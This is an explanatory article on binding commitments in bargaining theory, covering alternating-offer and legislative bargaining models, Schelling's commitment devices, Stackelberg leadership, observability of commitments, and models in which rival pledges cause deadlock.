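# Binding commitments in sequential multi-party bargaining

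## Bargaining and binding commitments: the basic models

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory and economics, studies how two or more parties divide a gain that they can get only by agreeing, as when a firm and a union settle a wage, legislators split a budget, or governments trade tariff cuts. Sometimes a party can make a binding commitment, an irreversible move that removes one of its own later options or makes that option too damaging to choose. For example, a union leader might stake their job on a public promise to accept no less than a certain wage, or a buyer might sign a contract with one seller while still negotiating with the others.

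Giving up options can be an advantage in bargaining. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled seeing this in foreign-aid and military negotiations. Against a single opponent, the party that visibly binds itself first can take most of what is being divided, but this advantage becomes unreliable when three or more parties have to agree.

### The gain and the fallback

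A developer has a project worth 100 and needs land from several owners to build it. Suppose first that one owner holds all the land, which is worth 20 to them as a field. If the talks fail, the developer gets nothing and the owner keeps land worth 20. These are their disagreement payoffs. The surplus is the total gain from agreement, which here is 80. Bargaining models usually set the disagreement payoffs at zero, which would make the surplus the full 100, often scaled to 1 where shares are easier to read than sums.

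### Which threats to believe

Parties to a negotiation often make threats. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, show how game theorists separate believable threats from empty ones, using a market with one established firm and a possible competitor. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the established firm gets 5. If it enters and the established firm cooperates, each gets 2. If it enters and the established firm starts a price war, each gets 0.

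A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own strategy. This game has two. In one, the competitor enters and the established firm cooperates. In the other, the competitor stays out because the established firm plans to respond to entry with a price war. That threat is empty, because once the competitor has entered, the established firm gets 0 from a price war and 2 from cooperation. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out empty threats by requiring every party to do the best it can from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Only the first equilibrium, entry followed by cooperation, is subgame perfect.

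If the established firm can irrevocably commit to the price war at the outset, the competitor stays out and the established firm gets 5 instead of 2. The firm benefits because it has removed an option that it would later have wanted to use.

### One offer, then many

The simplest bargaining model is the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a surplus of 1, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. After a rejection, both get nothing. Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, working out the last move first. The responder accepts any positive offer because rejecting it would leave her with nothing. The proposer foresees this and has no reason to make any particular positive offer, since the responder would also accept a smaller one. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the proposer asks for everything and the responder, who gains nothing by refusing, accepts.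 If the surplus comes in indivisible units, such as two coins, there is a second equilibrium in which the responder would reject an offer of nothing, so the proposer offers one coin.

People do not behave like this. Osborne and Rubinstein asked 19,000 students to imagine dividing $100 with another person. About half proposed an even split, and only about 11% offered the other person $0 or $1. They attribute this to the model's mistaken assumption that people care only about their own money, when many want a fair division and many would reject an insulting offer. The ultimatum game is therefore a better guide to the value of making the last offer than to the amounts people will offer.

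Most negotiations allow a counteroffer, and then time matters. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of 1 received one round later. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher δ means a more patient party. With δ = 0.9, each round of delay reduces the value today of whatever is left to divide by a tenth. Suppose the responder in the ultimatum game may reject the first offer and make a final offer in a second round. That second round is itself an ultimatum game, so the responder would take the whole surplus there, which is worth 0.9 today. This 0.9 is the responder's continuation value, which is the value today of what a party expects to get if today's offer is rejected and bargaining goes on. The first proposer therefore has to offer 0.9 and keeps 0.1.

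So the right to speak last is worth a great deal, which is awkward, since few real negotiations have a last round that everyone knows in advance. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, dealt with this by letting two parties take turns making offers with no final round. A short calculation gives the split when both parties have the same δ. Let x be the share that a proposer keeps. A responder who says no becomes the proposer one round later and keeps x then, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore has to offer δx and keeps the rest:

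x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ).

The responder gets δ/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer keeps 1/1.9, or about 0.526, and the responder gets about 0.474. The parties agree at once, and the proposer's advantage disappears as δ approaches 1.

This calculation assumes that every proposer keeps the same x, which has to be justified. Let M be the most that a proposer can get in any subgame perfect equilibrium and m the least. A responder accepts any offer above δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. A responder rejects any offer below δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. Together, these inequalities imply that M and m both equal 1/(1 + δ). If the parties differ in patience, with discount factors δ₁ for the proposer and δ₂ for the responder, the same reasoning gives the proposer (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). A proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 facing a responder with 0.8 keeps about 0.71. If the discount factors are swapped,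 the proposer keeps about 0.36.

The responder gets this share because it can make counteroffers. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if only one party can ever make offers, and both discount the future, that party gets everything immediately, however patient the other is.

A responder cannot get a larger share in this model just by insisting on it. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, points out that any division can be a Nash equilibrium if each side insists on it. But suppose the responder insists on 0.7 in every round. Getting 0.7 next round is worth 0.63 today, so the responder does better to accept an offer of 0.65, and the threat to reject anything below 0.7 is not credible. To make it credible, the responder would need a way to commit to rejecting such offers.

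### More than two parties

In group bargaining, the rules must specify who makes offers and how many parties must consent. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) presents the model on which most later work builds. In its basic form, one of n members is chosen at random, each with probability 1/n, to propose a division of the surplus, and the members vote on it. If the proposal wins at least q votes, where q is the quota, the game ends. Otherwise the process repeats, and the delay makes the surplus worth slightly less to everyone. With five members, q is 3 under majority rule and 5 under unanimity.

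Squintani's lecture notes *Models of Elections* work out the majority case. With five members and δ = 0.9, each member expects a fifth of the surplus, 0.2, before a proposer is chosen at random, because all five are in the same position. If a proposal fails, each member can expect 0.2 one round later, which is worth 0.18 today, so any member offered at least 0.18 votes yes. The proposer needs two other votes, so they offer 0.18 to each of two members, nothing to the other two, and keep 0.64. In general, the proposer keeps 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n). Under unanimity, the proposer must give 0.18 to each of the other four members and keeps 0.28, as Ray's formula of δ/n for each responder implies.

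Under either quota the first proposal passes. The proposer has no reason to make an offer that will fail, because waiting is worth only 0.18 to the proposer too, less than either 0.64 or 0.28. The outcome is efficient, meaning that no surplus is lost to delay or a bad contract. This makes the model a useful benchmark for studying commitment, because if delay appears once binding pledges are added, the pledges are the likely cause.

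The prediction depends on a restriction beyond subgame perfection, which alone allows only one outcome with two parties but almost any outcome with more. Squintani shows that with five or more members, and δ above (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)), any division of the surplus can be a subgame perfect equilibrium. For five members the threshold is 0.875, so δ = 0.9 is enough. Proposers keep to the expected division because a majority would vote down any other proposal and the next proposer would leave the offender with nothing. Ray gives a similar construction for unanimity, under a rule that whoever first rejects an offer makes the next one. It needs only three parties if δ exceeds one half, and some of the equilibria it supports waste part of the surplus.

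Economists usually respond by looking only at stationary equilibria, in which strategies depend on the current state of play and ignore the rest of the history, such as who broke ranks two rounds ago. That leaves the single prediction worked out above. Laboratory evidence gives some reason for caution. Kim (2017), in *One Bite at the Apple*, notes that proposers in experiments consistently keep more than an equal share but less than the model predicts. In Kim's own experiment, which barred a failed proposer from proposing again, participants tended to leave earlier proposers out of later coalitions. Much of this was retaliation, which stationary strategies rule out.

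Immediate agreement also depends on the voting procedure. It is the standard result when members must vote on each proposal without amendment. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) let a second member amend a proposal before the vote, and delay then typically occurs even in stationary equilibrium. The proposer does not know who will get the chance to amend, and offering enough to win over everyone who might do so is rarely worthwhile.

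### Two kinds of binding commitment

The phrase "binding commitment" covers two different things in this literature. One is a pledged position, a commitment that a party makes without anyone's consent to reject any deal that gives it less than a stated share. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) adds pledges of this kind to the Baron and Ferejohn model. Before each round, every member may pledge to hold out for a minimum share, and each pledge binds with a fixed success probability, ρ. Otherwise, the member finds a loophole and is free to concede. Everyone learns which pledges hold before anyone makes an offer.

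A bilateral contract is a binding agreement between two of the parties, signed while others are still negotiating. When the land belongs to several owners and the project needs every plot, the developer might sign with one owner at an agreed price before approaching the next. The two will sign only if both expect to gain. The other owners have no say in the contract, but it can change what is left for them.

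A pledge sets a minimum for one party's share and leaves the rest of the deal open, while a contract settles the terms between two parties but not what everyone else will get. Pledges can add up to more than the surplus, in which case no deal satisfies all of them. Contracts all signed by the same developer cannot conflict in this way, but the developer can end up paying for some of the land without getting the rest.

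### Four questions about any commitment

Commitments differ in whether the party making them can revoke them, and some last for only one round. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both parties in a two-party game make a new, visible pledge before each offer, at a small cost that rises with the share pledged. The proposer has no use for a pledge because it already chooses the offer. The responder pledges to refuse anything below the largest share the proposer would concede rather than wait. As the cost shrinks and the number of rounds grows, the Rubinstein shares are reversed, so with δ = 0.9 the proposer gets 0.474 and the responder 0.526. The parties still agree immediately, but Miettinen and Perea note that pledges that remained binding in later rounds would lead to inefficiency. Contracts also raise the question of revocability, because two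 signers can usually cancel a contract if both want to.

The effect of a commitment also depends on whether the other parties can see it. Suppose that in Rubinstein's game, with δ = 0.9, the responder has secretly pledged to refuse anything below 0.55 in the first round. The proposer offers 0.474, and the responder refuses. The responder then becomes the proposer and gets 0.526 a round late, which is worth 0.474 at the start, so the responder gains nothing from the pledge. The original proposer's payoff, also valued at the start, falls from 0.526 to 0.426. Had the original proposer known of the pledge, conceding 0.55 and keeping 0.45 would have been better than waiting.

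The third question is when the commitment is made. A responder in the ultimatum game who pledges, before any offer, to refuse less than 0.6 will get 0.6, because the proposer prefers 0.4 to nothing. If the responder makes the same pledge after an offer of 0.1, it only prevents a deal. For contracts, the question is which owner signs first and what the later owners know when they sign.

Commitments also differ in whether they are conditional on what others do. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, uses "commitment" only for unconditional moves, such as a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the window, and calls conditional moves threats and promises. Binding commitments in the wider sense include both. A cash-offer contract is a bilateral contract with payment made at signing, whatever happens with the other parties. Under a contingent contract, payment is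 due only if the remaining parties also sign. If the last owner refuses to sell, a developer with cash-offer contracts has already paid for land on which the project cannot go ahead, while a developer with contingent contracts owes the earlier owners nothing.

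## What one party gains by committing first

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) gave the classic account of why a party might want to bind itself. In a house sale where each side knows what the house is worth to the other, any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum is better for both than no sale. But at any price in that range, at least one side would have conceded more rather than lose the sale, and the other side knows it. Each side concedes only if it expects that the other will not. Rubinstein's model later settled the price by assuming that both sides lose from delay. In Schelling's account, one party can settle it by voluntarily and irreversibly giving up its own freedom to concede.

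In his example, the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants to pay $16,000. Suppose the seller would rather keep the house than sell it for less than $15,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 does not help the buyer, because the seller knows the buyer would still gain $2,000 by paying $18,000. The buyer could make the claim true, for instance by moving their business so that the house was less convenient, but that would destroy the gain the two are bargaining over.

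A buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and shows it to the seller. If the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house, they forfeit $5,000.

| Price | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 |

At any price above $16,000, the buyer is now better off walking away. The seller, who could have held out for almost $20,000, has to choose between $16,000 and no sale, and takes $16,000. The bet costs the buyer nothing, because they never pay the forfeit.

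The bet has to be at least $4,000, the buyer's gain at the target price. With a forfeit of only $3,000, the buyer would still accept a price of $16,900, since the total cost of $19,900 is below what the house is worth to them. The buyer also needs to know the seller's minimum. If it were $16,500, the bet would prevent a sale that could have produced a surplus of $3,500. The seller also has to care mainly about money. Schelling allowed that an enraged seller might refuse out of spite, as many people refuse insulting offers in the ultimatum game.

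Schelling then imagined a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets the house at that price, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". Bargaining becomes an ultimatum game in which the first to speak makes the offer. If only some people believe in the oath, and everyone knows who they are, the believers have the advantage, because anyone else's price is only an opening bid. If the parties bargain by post, two binding letters can cross and leave them with no deal.

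A party can commit first even when no rule sets the order of moves. In *On the Nash Bargaining Solution with Noise*, two parties share a surplus of uncertain size, and each can commit to a demand immediately or wait until the size is public. When the uncertainty is small, the game has two strict equilibria, in which either party would lose by changing its strategy. In each, one party takes almost the whole surplus.

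### How parties bind themselves

Schelling noted that the real world has no simple, universal way to make such a commitment. Most devices are ambiguous or work only sometimes, so it matters a great deal who can use them.

A party can commit itself by bargaining through an agent with fixed instructions. A board of directors might authorize a buyer's agent to pay at most $16,000 and be unable to meet again for several months. A seller who knows this has no reason to ask for more. Schelling saw the same advantage for the US executive when it negotiates with other governments under limits set by law and Congress will not reconvene in time to change them. An agent can also have incentives that the principal lacks. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than a private driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

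A party can also commit itself through public statements. Suppose a union wants an hourly wage of $2 and expects the employer to offer $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that the employer can afford $2 and that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. The officials would then lose their positions if they conceded, and the employer can see this. Governments can do the same by stirring up public opinion before international talks. This works only if the public learns both the opening demand and the final terms, so an opponent with no public of its own may insist on secret talks.

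A party can also stake the reputation it carries into other negotiations. A union that deals with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken its position with all the others. An employer with a single plant and a single union cannot say the same. The employer's best reply may be to make the outcome hard to compare with the demand, for example by offering fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly wage. This gives the union a way to retreat, which also makes its commitment less convincing.

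Schelling thought commitments to principles were usually firmer than commitments to numbers. A union will find it hard to convince anyone that $2.07½ an hour is final when $2.02¼ is so close, but it can commit to the principle that wages rise with the cost of living, which may work out to $2.07½. Principles leave room for argument, though. An opponent who can show that "productivity" has several meanings may be able to weaken a commitment to productivity-based pay.

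These examples make the tactic plausible but do not show how often it works. Schelling cautioned that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator used it deliberately, by instinct or by accident.

### Two firms and one market

In 1934, the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg worked out the gain from moving first for two firms selling the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus the firms' total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their outputs simultaneously, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Economists call this the Cournot outcome. It is a Nash equilibrium because a firm whose rival produces 4 earns the most by producing 4 itself.

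Now suppose one firm, the leader, chooses its output first, and the other, the follower, sees that choice before making its own. If the leader produces L, the follower's most profitable output is half of what remains, (12 − L)/2. The price is then also (12 − L)/2, so the leader earns L(12 − L)/2. This is highest when L is 6. The follower then produces 3, the price is 3, the leader earns 18, and the follower earns 9.

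The leader gains only if it cannot change its output later. Once the follower has settled on an output of 3, the leader would prefer to cut its own to 4.5, which would raise the price to 4.5 and its profit to 20.25. If the follower expected that cut, it would produce more than 3. So the leader has to rule out the cut in advance, like the established firm that commits to a price war.

The commitment also lowers the firms' combined profit from 32 to 27, because the leader gains 2 and the follower loses 7. Their customers benefit from the lower price. In the house sale, the commitment moved money from the seller to the buyer without changing the total surplus.

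### Committing to a probability

A leader can sometimes do even better by committing to a mixed strategy, which chooses among moves with set probabilities. The follower knows the probabilities but not which move will be chosen. For example, a tax office may announce that it will audit one return in twenty without saying which ones.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the gain from commitment with a two-by-two game. Its payoffs fit a simplified version of the two-firm market, in which the leader chooses a large or small output and the follower cuts its output or holds it steady. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

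| | Follower cuts back | Follower holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a large output** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader produces a small output** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the small output gives the leader 1 more than the large one, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects the leader to choose the small output and doesn't cut back, and each gets 1. If the leader visibly commits to the large output, the follower cuts back and the leader gets 2. The leader can do better still by committing to choose the large output with a probability just above one half. Cutting back is still better for the follower, so the leader gets 2 when it chooses the large output and 3 when it chooses the small one, or nearly 2.5 on average.

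von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved a general result for two-player games with a finite number of moves. The payoffs that a leader can get form an interval, because a follower who is indifferent between two replies may choose either. In generic games, those without coincidental ties in the payoffs, the interval shrinks to a single number. As a set, these payoffs are at least as good for the leader as the payoffs the same player could get in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. In a generic game, then, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy never does worse than in any Nash equilibrium.

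Suppose the leader commits to its strategy from any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply. If that strategy mixes several moves, at least one of them gives the leader no less than its average equilibrium payoff. In a game without ties, the leader can adjust its own probabilities slightly so that the follower strictly prefers that move.

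The result also holds for correlated equilibria, in which an outside device privately recommends a move to each player and neither gains by disobeying. Each move the device might recommend to the follower implies a set of odds on the leader's moves, and the recommended move is a best response to those odds. The leader can commit to the set of odds that gives it the highest payoff, so it gets at least its average payoff in the equilibrium.

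A leader who can commit only to a single move may do worse than if neither player had committed. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a player who visibly commits to heads always loses. A player who commits to an even chance of heads and tails still breaks even on average. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, in games without ties, a single move can be the leader's best commitment only if that move and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium. So in these games, if the best commitment gives the leader more than every Nash equilibrium, it must randomize between moves.

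A commitment may also rule out only some of the leader's moves. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier's *The Limits of Commitment* studies a leader who first picks one set of actions from a given collection, then chooses an action from that set at the same time as the follower acts. If the sets are neighbouring intervals, such as low, medium and high outputs, the leader's payoff lies between the Cournot and Stackelberg payoffs. With other kinds of sets, the leader can end up below its lowest Cournot payoff, because the restriction can create a new equilibrium that the leader would have escaped if it could choose an action outside the set.

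### Where the guarantee fails with three players

The 2004 result does not extend to games with three or more players, because several followers respond to each other as well as to the leader. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) found that most of their conclusions fail in such games.

Suppose a trader with one item to sell can set up in the north market or the south market. Two friends will each visit one of the markets, and care only about visiting the same one. The trader earns 1 if at least one friend turns up. If all three choose simultaneously, there is an equilibrium in which everyone goes north and another in which everyone goes south, and the trader earns 1 in both. In the only other kind of equilibrium, each friend tosses a coin, so wherever the trader goes, at least one friend turns up with probability 0.75. The trader therefore gets at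 least 0.75 in every Nash equilibrium.

If the trader commits first and visibly chooses north, the friends may both go south, because neither wants to go north alone, and the trader then earns nothing. In one subgame perfect equilibrium, the friends always go together to the market where the trader is less likely to be. The trader's best commitment in that equilibrium is to toss a coin, which gives 0.5, so committing first lowers the trader's payoff by at least 0.25.

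The proof for two players fails here because committing to an equilibrium strategy no longer ensures the equilibrium reply. The friends can coordinate in other ways, some of them bad for the trader. The trader's payoff from committing first is no longer a single number and can be anything from 0.5 to 1, depending on how the friends coordinate. Each friend strictly prefers to follow the other, so this range does not depend on a coincidental tie. The two-player result still holds in the best case, because the friends may go wherever the trader goes.

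The comparison with correlated equilibria fails for a different reason. One ally's public commitment is a poor substitute for secret coordination between two allies. Suppose that two allies each choose heads or tails, and both win if they choose the same side and an opponent guesses the other. If a private signal tells them both heads or both tails with equal probability, they win half the time. If one ally instead publicly commits to playing heads with probability p, the other ally and the opponent play the rest of the game knowing p. The allies then win with probability p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter.

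### What the follower has to see

Models of commitment usually assume that one party moves first and that the other sees that move without error. In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1992; journal version 1995), Bagwell separated these assumptions and found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the first mover's advantage. The result concerns pure-strategy equilibria, in which nobody randomises.

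Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, use the payoffs in the table above to show why. Suppose that the follower gets a correct signal of the leader's output 99% of the time. The leader cannot always choose the large output in equilibrium, because the follower would then know the leader's choice in advance, treat any signal of a small output as a mistake, and cut back whatever it saw. The leader would then do better with the small output, which pays 3 instead of 2. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the leader produces the small output and the follower ignores the signal and holds. Each gets 1, as if the leader had never moved first. The argument also holds if the signal is wrong one time in a million.

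van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. Bagwell's example has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. With 1% noise, the leader chooses the large output 99% of the time. A follower who sees a signal of a large output always cuts back. When the signal shows a small output, the chance that the leader really did choose it equals the chance of a false signal, so the follower is indifferent, and cuts back about 49% of the time. That makes the leader indifferent too, since both outputs earn it about 1.99. Writing ε for the probability of a wrong signal, the leader gets 2 − ε/(1 − 2ε), which approaches 2 as the noise disappears. Even with 10% noise it gets 1.875.

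So a little noise need not hurt the leader much, provided that the parties play this equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that favours it. The case for the pure equilibrium, however, is that it is strict, while the mixed one requires the follower to randomise in exact proportions with nothing to gain from doing so. Oechssler and Schlag studied which equilibrium emerges when players in large populations gradually switch to strategies with higher payoffs. Most of the adjustment processes they analysed could lead to the Cournot outcome. In finite populations with rare random changes of strategy, it was the long-run result whenever the population was larger than 1/ε, where ε is the noise level (100 players with 1% noise). Only a process in which players always move towards the best reply to current play led uniquely to the Stackelberg outcome.

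Laboratory evidence favours van Damme and Hurkens. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, ran a similar game with no noise, 1% noise and 10% noise. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds against changing opponents. The number of leaders choosing the large output rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last with 1% noise, and from 7 to 14 with 10% noise. If noise had destroyed the value of commitment, leaders should have abandoned the large output as they gained experience. The version without noise showed no such trend, with 15 leaders choosing the large output at first and 14 at the end, and Huck and Müller suspected that the participants were bored. A few followers refused to cut back when they saw a large output, even though this lowered their own payoff, much as Schelling's spiteful seller might.

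The advantage of committing first can disappear even without noise. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, the follower can see the leader's action perfectly but has to pay a small cost to look. In many standard games, the equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if the action were invisible. A follower who is sure of what the leader has done will not pay to check, so the leader has no reason to keep to the commitment. Allowing for players who make mistakes restores the value of committing.

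The defence based on mixed strategies extends to larger groups, with some exceptions. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that in generic games with any number of players, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small. It need not be the outcome the leader wanted. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* shows that the result fails in a class of games where the value of a commitment depends on prices that other parties then choose from a continuous range. The exception matters for bargaining because parties often commit first and settle a price afterwards.

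### Paying to cancel a commitment

A commitment that everyone can see may still be reversible. Schelling pointed out this weakness in his own house example. The third party collects $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which the buyer will not do. So the seller can offer the third party $100 to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell the house for $16,000 otherwise. The third party is better off accepting, since it would otherwise get nothing. Once the bet is cancelled, the buyer's limit returns to $20,000.

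The third party might ask for more than $100, because the cancellation could be worth up to $4,000 to the seller. Whatever the third party charges, the bet has only moved the bargaining to a different pair of people. Schelling explained this by distinguishing a transfer from a real cost. The $5,000 forfeit would only transfer money from the buyer to the third party, so if all three can negotiate together, the range of possible prices is as wide as it was before the bet.

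The buyer can make cancellation harder by choosing a third party who is expensive to reach, or by betting with many people. Suppose the buyer makes 50 separate bets of $100. Cancelling any one bet raises the price the seller can get by at most $100, so the seller will not bother if each cancellation costs more than that to arrange. Schelling also imagined firms that specialise in holding such claims and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. The seller could not buy off such a firm in a single case, because giving way once would damage all its other business.

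It also matters who can release the committed party. Schelling distinguished commitments to third parties from promises, which are commitments to the other party in the bargain. A promise reassures the other party because they can enforce it, but they can also waive it, so it does not help the promiser refuse a concession they want. Releasing a signer from a contract is more complicated when the contract affects other people. Commitments that rest on reputation are harder to undo by payment, because there may be no single person to pay. An employer can buy out one holder of a bet more easily than it can change the minds of all the union members to whom an official has promised $2 an hour.

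## When two parties both try to commit

Two binding pledges can leave the parties with no deal, as in Schelling's example of letters that cross in the post. A party that knows of the other's pledge can avoid this by giving way. Deadlock therefore arises when the parties pledge without seeing each other's pledges, or when each hopes the other's will not hold. Whether sensible parties would take that risk depends largely on what happens when one later wants to back down.

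### Demands first, costs later

The economist Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of this problem in 1982. Two parties simultaneously demand shares of a surplus of 1. If the demands total 1 or less, the parties reach a deal. If they total more, each party privately learns how large a penalty it would suffer for backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has left for it. If both stick, both get nothing. A union leader who promises the members $2 an hour is in a similar position, finding out only later how angry they would be about $1.80.

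Crawford's general model was too hard to solve, so he focused on the case in which backing down costs either nothing or more than any deal could be worth. The probability that a commitment succeeds, ρ, is then the probability that the cost is prohibitive. Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (2011) works through a simplified version in which two parties who both back down meet halfway between their demands.

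Suppose ρ is 0.4 and one party demands half. The other could also demand half and get 0.5 for certain. If it demands 0.75 instead, there are four possibilities.

| Who can back down | Probability | Payoff to the party demanding 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other party | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Only the party demanding 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.625 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 0 |

The higher demand brings 0.525 on average, which is more than the safe half. The calculation assumes that both parties back down whenever they can do so without penalty, and with these demands they would want to. The party that asked for half, for example, expects 0.325 from backing down and 0.30 from holding out.

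Dutta shows that when ρ is below one half, at least one party can gain from a gamble of this kind whenever the two demands are compatible, so every equilibrium carries a risk of deadlock. In one equilibrium, both parties demand (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.7 here. They deadlock with probability ρ², or 0.16, and each gets 0.42 on average.

A higher ρ makes the gamble less attractive, because the other party is more likely to be stuck too. At ρ = 0.6, a party facing a demand for half would have to ask for more than the whole surplus to gain, so an even split can be an equilibrium. The risky equilibrium remains, though. If each party expects the other to demand 0.8, both do so, and they deadlock 36% of the time.

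### Pledges that cost a little and may fail

Ellingsen and Miettinen reached a starker result in *Disagreement and Authority* (2007) and a 2008 article by adding a small cost of making a pledge. Each party either stays flexible or incurs a cost c to pledge to claim a share of the surplus. In the simplest case, two flexible parties divide the surplus equally. A flexible party that meets a pledge accepts whatever the pledge leaves. If two pledges add up to more than 1, the surplus is lost. Let c be 0.01, and suppose at first that pledges always hold, so ρ = 1.

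If pledging were free, it would be an equilibrium for each party to pledge to take half the surplus, since neither could then ask for more without causing a deadlock. With a pledging cost of 0.01, each party gets 0.49, and either could get 0.50 by staying flexible and accepting the half that the other's pledge leaves. But if one party stays flexible, the other should pledge to take the whole surplus instead, which gets it 0.99.

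Ellingsen and Miettinen used iterated strict dominance to find which strategies remain. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other party does. Nobody has a reason to use a strictly dominated strategy, so the analyst removes it, then checks whether any remaining strategy is now strictly dominated.

The first round removes every pledge of half or less. Against a flexible party, such a pledge brings at most half, which a party can get by staying flexible without paying c. Against another pledge, a flexible party gets everything the pledge leaves, and no pledge could bring more. Staying flexible is therefore always better by at least c. The remaining pledges all exceed half, so any two of them conflict.

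The second round removes every pledge between one half and the whole surplus. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates the argument. Instead of pledging 0.7, a party can pledge the whole surplus with probability 0.7 and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible party, the pledge of 0.7 earns 0.69, while this mixture earns 0.843 on average. Against a conflicting pledge, the pledge of 0.7 loses 0.01, while the mixture loses at most 0.007.

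That leaves two strategies, staying flexible and committing to demand everything, and three equilibria. In two of them, one party demands everything and the other gives way. In the third, each party commits to demanding everything with probability 1 − 2c, or 0.98, so they clash about 96% of the time and each expects a payoff of 0.01. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only alternative to conflict was for one side to have authority over the other.

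Now suppose that pledges have loopholes, so that each holds only with probability ρ, and a party whose pledge fails still pays c. This simplifies the second round, because pledging everything is now better than pledging 0.7. Whatever the other party does, it may end up flexible, and a successful pledge of everything then brings 1 instead of 0.7. If the other party's pledge holds, a successful pledge of either size brings nothing.

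With ρ = 0.6 and c = 0.01, a party's average payoffs are as follows.

| | Other party stays flexible | Other party pledges everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **Pledge everything** | 0.79 | 0.31 |

The party's expected payoff of 0.31 comes from two outcomes. With probability 0.24, only its own pledge holds and it takes the whole surplus. With probability 0.16, neither pledge holds and it gets half. Together these give 0.32, and subtracting the cost of pledging leaves 0.31.

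Pledging everything is better in both columns, so both parties do it, and this is the only equilibrium. They clash with probability ρ², or 0.36. Each gets 0.31, but would have got 0.50 if both had stayed flexible. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off.

Even a small chance that pledges fail can have this effect. When pledges always hold, a party that expects the other to pledge everything has nothing to gain by doing the same. If the other's pledge might fail, pledging everything gives the party a chance of being the only one whose pledge holds. At ρ = 0.99, staying flexible against a pledge of everything brings 0.005 on average, while pledging everything in return brings about 0.01 before the cost. If c is less than about 0.005, both parties pledge everything and clash 98% of the time, and the two equilibria in which one side gives way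 disappear.

The result depends on c, the cost of a pledge, being low. In this version of the model, both parties pledge everything if c is below ρ(1 − ρ)/2, which is 0.12 when ρ is 0.6. At that ρ, if c is between 0.12 and 0.3, there are again equilibria in which one party pledges and the other gives way. Above 0.3, pledging isn't worthwhile even against a flexible party, so neither party pledges and the two share equally. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) extends the analysis to three or more parties.

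### The price of backing down

In the 2008 model, a party whose pledge fails has to concede, whatever the other party does. Dutta questioned this because a party that can back down with little loss still has a choice, and will want to hold out if it expects the other to concede. The model also gives a pledge of 0.99 the same chance of success as a pledge of 0.6. Yet a larger demand makes the other side less willing to concede, because it leaves them a smaller share.

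Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, lets the cost of backing down take any value in a range, and both parties learn it almost exactly before they decide whether to concede. In one example, the Indian government would not accept the campaigner Anna Hazare's demands about an anti-corruption bill. At first, nobody could be sure which side the public would take. Opinion polls and rallies soon showed enormous support for Hazare, who would have lost credibility with his supporters by retreating. The government had less to lose, and it backed down.

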